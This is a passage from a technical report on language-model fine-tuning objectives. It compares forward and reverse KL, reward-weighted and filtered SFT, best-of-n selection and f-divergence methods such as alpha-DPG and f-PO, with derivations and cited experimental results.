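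A token-level objective keeps only the sum inside the brackets, so either the target or the policy can generate the text. The two directions of KL and two sources of text give four combinations, which *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) and other papers compare experimentally. Only forward KL on the target's text and reverse KL on the policy's own text equal a KL divergence between whole responses.

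Even when computed on the policy's own text, token-level reverse KL usually has a different gradient from sequence-level reverse KL. Each token affects which text comes later, so the full gradient includes that token's effect on all later divergences. Zucchet and Linderman note that most distillation code drops this term. Dropping it makes the updates less noisy but biased, and in general they no longer follow the gradient of any fixed objective.

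Whether the divergence is computed over sequences or tokens also changes which probabilities are tiny. If every token in a 100-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.00003. Sequence-level reverse KL multiplies the gradient on that response by 0.00003, but a token-level comparison with a teacher multiplies each token's gradient by 0.9 whenever training reaches the prefix before that token. Suppose instead that a correct solution contains just one token that is unlikely under the policy, with probability 0.01. A divergence over the full vocabulary can raise that token's probability even when the sampled response contains a different token. A verifiable reward can't do this until the policy samples a complete correct response.

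### Which case describes language models?

Language models are flexible, but their training is short. Wu and colleagues needed 200 to 250 epochs for their toy distributions to converge, but trained their language models for only 10 or 20. After this shorter training, the two directions gave different models, though neither was always better. One instruction-following test used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. On it, a small GPT-2 student scored 23.5 with forward KL and 22.6 with reverse KL, while a TinyLLaMA student scored 22.2 with forward KL and 24.0 with reverse KL.

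*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the two divergences share an optimum only with sufficient capacity and exact optimization, which are rare when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than its teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, a 546-million-parameter student of a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The comparison favors forward KL, which minimizes something close to cross-entropy, but the gap shows that the two runs produced different models.

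Forward KL can also be slow to converge. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) study a target that is uniform over some tokens and zero on the rest. The remaining divergence eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to training time, so halving it requires doubling the training time. A softmax could match the zeros exactly only if the differences between scores were infinite.

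Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, tested the vanishing reverse gradient in a language model. The teacher could read a document that listed 64 keys with random codes, and the student was the same model without the document. The codes had negative log-probabilities of 21 to 632 nats under the untrained student; even 21 nats is less than one chance in a billion. In the easiest setting they plot, forward KL reached its final accuracy within 100 steps, while reverse KL was still improving at step 400. With 23-token codes at about 185 nats, or roughly one chance in 3,000 per token, reverse KL stalled and forward KL matched the teacher. Both results held whether the teacher or the student generated the text.

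Random codes are an extreme case, because the student's prior training doesn't help it predict them. Cho and colleagues recommend keeping reverse KL when the teacher and student differ only modestly. RL with a strong penalty is closer to that situation, because its target stays near the starting policy.

With a weak penalty, a rare correct response can stay rare either because optimization is slow or because the target distribution gives it little probability. Suppose its starting probability is 0.0001, correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.05. If it is the only correct response, the target gives it more than 99.99 percent of the probability, so if training fails to find it, the cause is slow optimization. If another correct response is a thousand times as common, the target preserves that ratio, and the rare response gets less than 0.1 percent even with perfect optimization.

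## Does fine-tuning on reward-filtered samples minimize forward KL?

Fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring responses minimizes a forward KL divergence, but the target distribution depends on where the responses came from and how the trainer selected or weighted them. One choice of weights makes the target the reward-tilted policy, so training with an ordinary likelihood loss can target the same distribution as KL-regularized RL. Most trainers keep only the correct responses, which gives a slightly different target. Repeating the process with the newly trained model can change the target again.

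### Filtering and weighting

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, the trainer discards those with low rewards, and the model trains on the rest with the usual SFT loss. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) gives STaR (2022) as an example. In STaR, a model reasons toward answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), STaR also gets extra examples by showing the model the correct answer while it writes its reasoning. RAFT, a similar method, trains only on responses with positive rewards.

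Other methods keep every response and multiply its loss by a weight. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) traces this approach to reward-weighted regression, which Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Peters and Schaal (2007) developed long before researchers applied it to language models.

A filter is a weight of 1 for the responses it keeps and 0 for the others, so one derivation covers both approaches. Let q(y | x) be the sampler, the distribution that the responses come from. Let w(x, y) be a weight of zero or more, and let w̄(x) be its average over the sampler's responses. The distribution

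π_w(y | x) = q(y | x) w(x, y) / w̄(x)

sums to one. Replacing q × w with w̄ × π_w in the loss gives

E_q[−w(x, y) log π(y | x)]

= −w̄(x) Σ π_w(y | x) log π(y | x)

= w̄(x) [H(π_w) + KL(π_w || π)].

Only the KL term depends on the policy. Weighted SFT therefore fits the policy to π_w by minimizing forward KL, and each prompt counts in proportion to its average weight. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* to work out when weighted SFT can replace RL with verifiable rewards.

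### Which weights give which target?

The table shows the target for several samplers and weights in the running example, where the reference policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), only C is wrong and β is 0.5.

| Sampler | Weight | Target (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 if correct, 0 if not | (0.667, 0.333, 0) |
| Reference | exp(r/β) | (0.657, 0.328, 0.015) |
| Reference | r, after adding 1 to every reward | (0.632, 0.316, 0.053) |
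| Human writers (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | exp(r/β) | (0.605, 0.363, 0.033) |

The filter's target is the reference policy conditioned on success. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the policy with the smallest reverse KL to the reference among those that are always correct.

Shu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor per prompt, exp(r/β) is the only weighting of the reference policy's samples that gives the reward-tilted policy. Samples from another distribution q, such as the human writers in the last row, need an additional factor of π_ref/q. STaR's extra examples also come from a different distribution, because the model is given the answer when it generates them, so the combined target is no longer the reference policy conditioned on success.

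Weighting samples by raw rewards of 1 and 0 is equivalent to filtering them, but with graded rewards the target depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the reward-tilted policy, but under raw-reward weighting it puts C back into the target.

Advantages, which are rewards minus their average, cause a worse problem because some are negative. In the example they are 0.1 for A and B and −0.9 for C, so the loss is

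−0.06 log π(A) − 0.03 log π(B) + 0.09 log π(C).

It falls without limit as π(C) approaches zero, so there is no target to fit. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same instability in image generators and controls it by limiting how far each update can move the model. Exponentiating the advantage also avoids the problem. Subtracting the average then only rescales the prompt's weights, so exp(advantage/β) again gives the reward-tilted policy.

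The filter's target and the tilted policy are close in the example because the reference policy is usually right. If only 1 percent of its responses were correct, the tilted policy at β = 0.5 would be correct 7 percent of the time, while the filter's target would always be correct. The filter's target would still score lower on the RL objective J, by β log(1/0.07), or about 1.3, because it moves so far from the reference. Most developers with a reliable checker would prefer the policy that is always correct, but when the reward model is fallible, the penalty is useful because it limits how much the policy relies on the model's scores.

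### Best-of-n selection

Another common filter keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt. Best-of-n distillation trains a model on the selected responses, so that a single response from the trained model resembles the best of n from the original.

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, derive the target for a general class of such rules. If ties never occur, a response with reward r wins when the other n − 1 responses all score lower. This has probability F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score below r. The winners therefore follow

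π_ref(y | x) × n F(r(x, y))ⁿ⁻¹.

The winners' distribution is a reward-tilted policy whose reward is proportional to log F(r) rather than r. Only the ranking of responses matters, so squaring a set of positive rewards would change exp(r/β) but not the winners. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference. The reverse KL from the winners' distribution to the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16.

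With 0/1 rewards and random tie-breaking, best-of-n matches the ordinary reward-tilted policy, but at a different β for each prompt. A fixed n tilts easy prompts more strongly than hard ones. In the running example, best-of-2 produces C only if both samples are C, so its target is (0.66, 0.33, 0.01), which corresponds to a β of 0.42. For a prompt with a 1 percent success rate, best-of-2 raises the rate to about 2 percent, which corresponds to a β of 1.43.

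### The cost of finite samples

If a model answers a prompt correctly 1 percent of the time, it needs 100 samples on average to produce one correct response, and 299 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one. If the trainer draws 16 responses per prompt, about 85 percent of such prompts produce no correct response.

A gentler target makes the available samples more informative, but it does not add correct responses. Shu and colleagues measure informativeness with the effective sample size, the number of direct samples from the target that would be equally informative. At a 1 percent success rate, 1,000 reference samples have an effective sample size of about 740 when β = 0.5. When β = 0.1, the tilted policy is correct 99.6 percent of the time, and the effective sample size is about 10, roughly the number of correct responses among the 1,000.

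Filtering removes prompts that have no correct responses, whereas exponential weighting keeps them and weights their responses equally, since every reward is 0. Training then imitates the incorrect responses. With unlimited samples, this would just reproduce the reference policy, but after several epochs on a small pool, the model may memorize particular mistakes.

Hard prompts have too little influence even when the model sometimes solves them. A filter's average weight w̄(x) is the prompt's success rate, so a prompt the model solves 90 percent of the time counts 90 times as much as one it solves 1 percent of the time. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same criticism of drawing an equal number of samples for every prompt. Dividing each prompt's weights by their average corrects the imbalance without changing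 any prompt's target, but it cannot help prompts with no successes.

Further training on the same pool does not fix poor coverage either. Shu and colleagues show that a policy restricted to the stored responses falls short of the best possible J by at least β log(1/m), where m is the reward-tilted policy's total probability on those responses. In the running example, a pool containing only A and C has m = 0.67, so the shortfall is at least 0.20. A neural network is not restricted to the stored responses, so it can do better than this bound by generalizing from other prompts. The bound applies more closely as the network comes closer to memorizing the pool.

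### Experiments with exponential weights

Shu and colleagues tested the exponential weights in their method BOLT (Boltzmann-Targeted SFT). It samples responses from the starting model once, scores them, divides each prompt's weights by their average and runs ordinary SFT. They compared it with Refit, which uses raw rewards as weights on the same kind of samples, and with GRPO, a group-based RL algorithm. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MATH (competition math problems).

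| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Hours | MATH accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.7 | – | 55.8 | – |
| Refit | 89.2 | 7.0 | 58.4 | 14.3 |
| BOLT | 90.7 | 6.8 | 62.0 | 13.8 |
| GRPO | 90.0 | 45.4 | 61.4 | 55.7 |

BOLT matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's accuracy, with differences of less than a point, in a quarter of the time or less. This is one of the few comparisons in which forward-KL and reverse-KL training have roughly the same target distribution, although GRPO only approximates the exact RL objective and generates fresh responses throughout training. Each result comes from a single run, so the small difference in accuracy is weak evidence about which KL direction is better.

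Shu and colleagues argue that BOLT outperforms Refit because it matches the RL target. That explanation is doubtful if the rewards are 1 or 0. Refit's target would then be the reference policy conditioned on success, which is always correct, whereas BOLT's target keeps some probability on wrong answers. If both methods fit their targets perfectly, Refit would produce the more accurate model. BOLT also normalizes the weights for each prompt, which gives hard prompts more influence and could account for some of the gain. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary normalization, exponentiation and temperature separately.

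They also tested resampling from the partly trained model. The best checkpoint's score rose from 90.7 to 91.7 percent for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, and from 92.4 to 94.1 percent for Qwen3.5-9B on the HumanEval programming test. Performance in one-shot training often peaked, then leveled off or declined. The resampling and one-shot runs had different computing budgets, so fresh samples may not be the only reason for the improvement.

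### Filtered SFT as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg connect filtered SFT to RL without a KL penalty. They rewrite the expected reward as an average over the reference policy's responses. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to u = π/π_ref, with rewards of zero or more, gives

E_π[r] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) r] ≥ E_ref[r log π] + constant.

With 0/1 rewards, the first term on the right is the reference policy's success rate times the log-likelihood of the correct responses. Filtered SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact at the reference policy and becomes looser as the policy moves away. For a prompt with a 1 percent success rate, a policy that fits the filter's target perfectly has an expected reward of 1, but the bound is only 0.056.

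Although this bound is loose, maximizing it also maximizes expected reward if a given response always earns the same reward. This may not hold when rewards are random. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the right one always gives 1. A reference policy that pulls each lever equally often produces twice as many successes on the right. Filtering keeps only the successes, so the training data doesn't show that the left lever often fails. Filtered SFT therefore learns to pull right two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6, although always pulling right would earn 1.

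Their alternative, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), multiplies the loss on each successful response by π_lag/π_ref, where π_lag is a recent copy of the policy. The reference policy then cancels in the weighted-SFT identity, and the target becomes proportional to π_lag × r, as if the trainer had sampled anew from the recent copy and filtered the results. In the lever example, each update halves the left lever's probability relative to the right's, so the policy ends up always pulling right. Qin and Springenberg clip the weights because a few samples could otherwise dominate the training data.

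They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. Ordinary SFT scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 60.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. iw-SFT scored 66.7 and 64.1 percent. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain there is three more correct answers. The weights only approximated those in the theory, because the examples came from a Gemini model whose probabilities were unavailable, and Qin and Springenberg used the starting model as the reference instead. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), iw-SFT was a baseline that trained stably but performed worse than the paper's own method.

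### Repeated rounds

If each round samples from the latest policy, weights the samples by exp(r/β) and fits its target exactly, k rounds give the same policy as one round at β/k. The same is true of RL when the reference is reset each round. Under these conditions, using forward KL instead of reverse KL in each round doesn't change the result.

Diversity can shrink over repeated rounds even when the policy fits each round's target perfectly. Suppose A still has a reward of 1 but B has a reward of 0.9. With β = 0.5, one round raises the ratio of A to B from 2 to 2.4, and 20 rounds raise it to 109. Minimizing forward KL pushes the policy to cover everything in the current round's target, but that target gives little probability to responses that earlier rounds have made rare.

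In return, later rounds are more likely to find rare correct responses. For a prompt with a 1 percent success rate, three rounds of exact updates at β = 0.5 would raise the rate to 7, 36 and then 80 percent. Shu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of samples, spreading them over such rounds is more likely to produce a success than drawing them all from the starting model. But the proof assumes exact updates. With eight samples per round, the first round would contain no success 92 percent of the time, and any improvement on that prompt would then have to come from training on other prompts.

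A 0/1 filter behaves differently, because filtering (2/3, 1/3, 0) a second time leaves it unchanged. In theory, repeated filtering should preserve the variety of correct responses, but it may not, partly because pools can be small. Suppose each round keeps eight correct responses and the model then reproduces their proportions exactly. In the running example, the chance that two random responses differ falls by an eighth per round on average, from 0.44 to 0.12 after ten rounds. If B is ever missing from a pool, it never returns. Real models generalize and do not copy a pool exactly, so they should lose variety more slowly.

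Training briefly between rounds can also reduce diversity, even when the loss and the reward stay the same. When the samples are drawn, the average gradient of the filtered log-likelihood is E_π[r ∇ log π], the same as the policy gradient of the expected reward. Refreshing the samples after every small step therefore turns filtered SFT into RL without a penalty. The ratio of A to B then grows from 2 to about 4, as in the earlier example of unpenalized RL, whereas fitting each round completely keeps it at 2.

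This overlap helps explain why *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found RAFT competitive with GRPO and another RL algorithm, PPO. In their experiments, GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts with only incorrect responses, which RAFT's filter also discards automatically.

Several rounds of filtering can also hurt accuracy. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran STaR and a version of ReST, another method that trains on filtered samples, for five rounds on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose and then fell under both methods. The paper suggests overfitting to easy examples as a possible cause. Its own method, which collects more of the difficult examples, kept improving, though by less each round.

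Trainers can counteract the loss of variety by changing how samples are weighted. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proposes discarding sampled solutions to which the model already assigns high probability, so that training concentrates on less common ones. For molecule generation, Anil and colleagues keep only one copy of each valid structure. In the running example, removing duplicates from a large pool would change the target from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), making the correct responses more evenly distributed than in the reference policy.

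## What happens when the distance to the target is generalized to an f-divergence?

Any f-divergence can replace forward or reverse KL as the measure of distance between the policy and its target. The target stays the same, but in experiments the choice of divergence has changed how models trade off accuracy and variety.

### The family of f-divergences

For a policy π, a target q and a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator, the definition given earlier is

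D_f(π || q) = Σ q(y) f(π(y)/q(y)).

The generator f assigns a penalty to the ratio t = π(y)/q(y). If the policy can produce responses that the target never produces, the ratio is infinite for those responses. The sum then gains a term equal to the policy's total probability on them multiplied by f′(∞), the slope that f approaches as t grows.

The table gives the generators for the order D_f(policy || target).

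| Divergence | Formula | f(t) | f′(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Σ q log(q/π) | −log t | 0 |
| Reverse KL | Σ π log(π/q) | t log t | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | mean KL from π and q to their average | ½[t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | 0.35 |
| Total variation | half the sum of absolute differences | ½ abs(t − 1) | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (π − q)²/q | (t − 1)² | ∞ |
| Squared Hellinger | Σ (√π − √q)² | (√t − 1)² | 1 |

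Replacing f(t) with t f(1/t) swaps the two distributions. This turns −log t into t log t, and it leaves the Jensen–Shannon, total variation and Hellinger generators unchanged because those divergences are symmetric. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f never changes the divergence, which is one reason published tables list different generators under the same name. Forward KL has f′(∞) = 0, so responses outside the target's support add nothing to it directly. Probability placed on them still raises the divergence indirectly, because it leaves less for responses within the support.

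An f-divergence has two main uses in fine-tuning. It can measure the distance to a fixed target, as in this section, or replace the KL penalty against the reference policy, which changes the target and is covered in the next section. Some recent methods compare other distributions. In *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), the divergence is between the policy's above-average and below-average responses. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the policy's pass rate by an f-divergence term that compares features of its responses with those of human demonstrations. That term has to stay positive, because a negative term would make the objective fall as the pass rate rose.

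### Turning a divergence into a reward

The policy can minimize any of these divergences using only its own samples. Differentiating the definition gives

∇D_f(π || q) = Σ q f′(π/q) ∇π/q

= Σ f′(π/q) ∇π

= E_π[f′(π/q) ∇ log π],

where the last step uses ∇π = π ∇ log π. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, prove this formula, including the case where the target is zero, and call the resulting method f-DPG.

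The ordinary policy gradient for a reward r is E_π[r ∇ log π]. Minimizing an f-divergence therefore looks like RL in which each sampled response earns a pseudo-reward of −f′(π/q). As in RL, subtracting a constant baseline reduces noise without biasing the gradient. The table shows the pseudo-reward for three responses, shifted so that a response with exactly the target's probability would earn zero. (Total variation has no defined slope at that point, so its values are unshifted.)

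| Divergence | Target is 10 times the policy | Target is a tenth of the policy | Target is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | 2.3 | −2.3 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.85 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chi-squared | 1.8 | −18 | −∞ |
| Squared Hellinger | 2.2 | −0.68 | −1 |

Forward KL gives very large rewards to responses that the policy writes too rarely, so one such response, if sampled, can dominate a batch. Reverse KL and chi-squared instead give very large penalties to responses that the policy writes too often.

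Two familiar methods are special cases. For reverse KL to the reward-tilted policy, the pseudo-reward is

−f′(π/q) = r/β − log(π/π_ref) − log Z − 1.

The last two terms are constants, so a baseline removes them. Multiplying the rest by β gives r − β log(π/π_ref), the modified reward of KL-regularized RL. For forward KL, the pseudo-reward is q/π, which gives the Distributional Policy Gradients method described earlier. Later papers call it KL-DPG to distinguish it from the other versions.

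Usually the trainer knows only an unnormalized score P(y) = Z q(y). Reverse KL doesn't need Z, but some other divergences do. Total variation, for example, depends on whether π exceeds q, which the trainer can't determine without Z. Because P(y)/π(y) averages to Z under the policy, Go and colleagues estimate Z with a running average of this ratio over all samples drawn so far. In the running example, a filter that removes C gives scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. If the current policy is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), samples of A, B and C contribute 0.75, 2 and 0. Their average under the policy is 0.9, which is Z, the reference policy's success rate. In a test where Go and colleagues could calculate Z directly, the estimates converged to the true value, and using that value from the start made no significant difference to the trained model.

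### Early comparisons with GPT-2

Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation, mostly on a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Some targets favored text with positive sentiment or a particular word. Others constrained the whole distribution, for example by requiring that half of all generated biographies be about women, a goal that no score for a single biography can express directly. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls this broader approach distribution matching and shows that RL from human feedback is a special case of it.

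On the sentiment task, where the target was a reward-tilted policy with β = 0.1, training with reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text. Its output had an entropy of 151, compared with 158 to 159 for the other divergences. It also came closest to the target in reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences.

When the target required a particular word, minimizing forward KL produced it in 45 percent of samples, compared with 60 percent for reverse KL and total variation and 66 percent for Jensen–Shannon. Even measured by forward KL, the result was further from the target than when other divergences were minimized. Go and colleagues attribute these poor results to noise. The starting model used "amazing" in about one text in a thousand and "Wikileaks" in about eight in a million, so the few successful samples received very large pseudo-rewards. Larger batches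 reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse than the others.

No divergence was best on every task. Jensen–Shannon usually gave a good compromise between satisfying the preference and staying diverse. Total variation performed poorly when the policy started close to the target, because its pseudo-reward jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 however small the mismatch is. On the sentiment task, the ranking of divergences stayed the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

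Go and colleagues took a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, a target it could certainly represent. Training with reverse KL narrowed the policy temporarily, as the reverse-KL gradient predicts. Entropy dropped sharply at first, but the policy then recovered and converged to the target.

### α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues apply f-DPG to verifiable rewards. Their target is the same as that of a 0/1 filter, the reference policy conditioned on success. Because reverse KL to this target is infinite for any softmax policy, they use α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 toward reverse KL at α = 1, with a multiple of squared Hellinger at the midpoint. For α between 0 and 1, the generator is

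f(t) = [tᵅ − αt − (1 − α)] / [α(α − 1)],

and the pseudo-reward is

−f′(π/q) = [(q/π)¹⁻ᵅ − 1] / (1 − α).

In training, they drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α) and cap the remaining expression at 10, because rare correct responses would otherwise make the updates unstable. The baseline is the average pseudo-reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

Under this rescaled version, an incorrect response always gets a reward of −1. A correct response whose probability under the policy is a tenth of its target probability gets 9 at α = 0, 4.6 at α = 0.25 and only 0.002 at α = 0.999. At α = 0, the method is KL-DPG, which has the same target and divergence as filtered SFT but draws fresh samples from the improving policy instead of reusing a fixed pool. As α approaches 1, the reward for every correct response approaches 0, while incorrect responses still get −1. Apart from a constant, this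 is a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, so training becomes ordinary RL without a KL penalty.

Kruszewski and colleagues also split the divergence into two parts. If s is the policy's success rate and π_correct is the policy restricted to correct responses and renormalized, then

D_α(π || q) = (1 − sᵅ) / [α(1 − α)] + sᵅ D_α(π_correct || q).

The first part measures the probability of wrong answers, and the second measures how far the policy's mix of correct answers is from the target's. At α = 0, the first part is −log s and the second is an ordinary forward KL. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays finite, so the more accurate policy scores better, and variety matters only between equally accurate policies.

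In the running example, the filtered target is (2/3, 1/3, 0). The table compares the reference policy, which has the right mix but is wrong 10 percent of the time, with a narrow policy that is wrong 1 percent of the time and nearly always writes A.

| Policy (A, B, C) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 100.0 |
| Narrow (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10.3 |

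The reference policy is closer to the target at α = 0 and α = 0.5, and the narrow policy is closer at the two higher values.

α-DPG also learns from some groups of samples that give GRPO no training signal. When every response in a group is correct, α-DPG at low α still favors the ones that the policy produces too rarely. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong, because its pseudo-rewards are then all equal.

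### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and held out 200 of 10,000 solvable problems for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, each using 128 problems with four attempts per problem. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. They estimated Z for each problem from its four attempts. In a comparison run, calculating Z in advance from 128 samples of the starting model gave no clear advantage.

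They then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem to measure accuracy (pass@1) and coverage (pass@256). Several baselines were RL algorithms without a KL penalty. Others were designed to preserve diversity through a strong penalty, a bonus for unlikely proofs, or direct training on pass@k.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
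| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

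Raising α increased accuracy and reduced coverage. The proofs also became less varied. The entropy of the lemmas they used fell from 4.14 for the starting model to 3.87 at α = 0.25 and 2.54 at α = 0.999. For GRPO without a penalty, it was similar, at 2.60. Training with either GRPO or α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the trained models no longer solved some problems that the starting model could occasionally solve.

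With 200 test problems, each problem accounts for half a point of pass@256. The best α-DPG model's margins are small: it solved four more problems than the starting model and two more than the model from pass@k training. Neighboring settings are hard to rank, since coverage fell by nine problems between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, then rose by four at α = 0.98. The gap of 15 problems between α = 0.25 and unpenalized GRPO is more convincing.

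Comparing values of α shows the effect of the divergence more clearly than comparing α-DPG with GRPO, because the target and the source of samples stay the same. Unpenalized GRPO has no unique target, so it differs from low-α training in more than the divergence. GRPO with a strong penalty scored almost the same as α-DPG with α = 0, even though their targets differ. Changing either the target or the divergence can therefore produce a similar balance of accuracy and coverage.

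None of the models came close to the filtered target, under which every attempt at a training problem would succeed. The results describe the models after 200 training steps, which may differ from what each divergence would eventually produce. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, a claim that others dispute, but they acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the training path from that of the final optimum. They suggest raising α gradually during training. If the resulting model keeps more diversity than one trained at high α throughout, the training path matters. They also note that α-DPG is unstable without the cap when α is about 0.5 or lower, and that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one starting model.

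### Choosing the divergence within a group of samples

A group of sampled responses is small enough to compare with a target exactly. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the current policy's probability for each response by the sampling policy's, then normalizes these ratios into shares that sum to one within the group. Before the first update, all the shares are equal. The target gives each response a share proportional to exp(r/τ), where the temperature τ plays the role of β. The trainer can minimize either forward or reverse KL between the two sets of shares.

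Qu and colleagues prove that the usual group-based policy gradient matches the first step of the reverse-KL version. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is equivalent to setting τ to that standard deviation.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the first forward-KL and reverse-KL updates for a prompt point in the same direction and differ only in size. The difference in size matters when a batch contains several prompts. Suppose one prompt has one correct response out of 16 and another has eight out of 16. With GRPO's temperature, the total upward push on the correct responses is 0.74 for the first prompt and 0.38 for the second under forward KL, compared with 0.24 and 0.50 under reverse KL. Forward KL gives more weight to the harder prompt, and reverse KL gives more to the easier one.

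Qu and colleagues found that minimizing the divergence exactly improved both pass@1 and pass@k over policy gradients with the same targets. They tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry. The forward-KL version was especially competitive. The extra weight on hard prompts may explain part of that advantage, separately from any tendency to cover more modes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also builds a target from each group of samples, but it keeps GRPO's loss and adds the matching loss to it.

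### Preference pairs

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, apply the same idea to a group of two, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l from a fixed dataset. They build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's implied probability that y_w is the better response is

ρ = σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]),

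where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The target gives y_w a probability of 1 − ε and y_l a probability of ε, so the loss is

(1 − ε) f(ρ/(1 − ε)) + ε f((1 − ρ)/ε).

With f(t) = −log t and ε approaching zero, this becomes −log ρ, which is DPO's loss. With f(t) = t log t, it becomes EXO's loss. Han and colleagues label DPO "reverse KL" and EXO "forward KL", but in this report's terminology DPO is forward KL and EXO is reverse KL. Their α also runs in the opposite direction to α-DPG's, so their best setting in one experiment, α = 0.1, is close to reverse KL.

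The f-PO experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge. Against the SFT model's summaries, DPO won 57.0 percent of comparisons, EXO 83.0 percent, and f-PO with an α-divergence 84.0 percent. Against the preferred summaries in the dataset, they won 30.5, 55.0 and 61.5 percent. Most of the improvement over DPO came with EXO's switch to reverse KL, but reverse KL also requires a positive ε to keep the loss finite. DPO sets ε to zero, which rewards an ever larger gap between the two responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction.

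For larger benchmarks, Han and colleagues combined f-PO with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adjusts for response length. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a model trained from the Llama-3-8B base model had a win rate of 28.2 percent with f-PO and 23.4 percent with SimPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the methods were nearly tied, at 33.5 percent for f-PO and 33.8 percent for SimPO. The f-PO figures are the best over a range of α values, which gives f-PO an advantage in close comparisons.

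## What happens when the penalty is generalized to an f-divergence?

When an f-divergence replaces the KL penalty, the target changes along with the objective, which becomes

J_f(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β D_f(π || π_ref).

### The optimal policy

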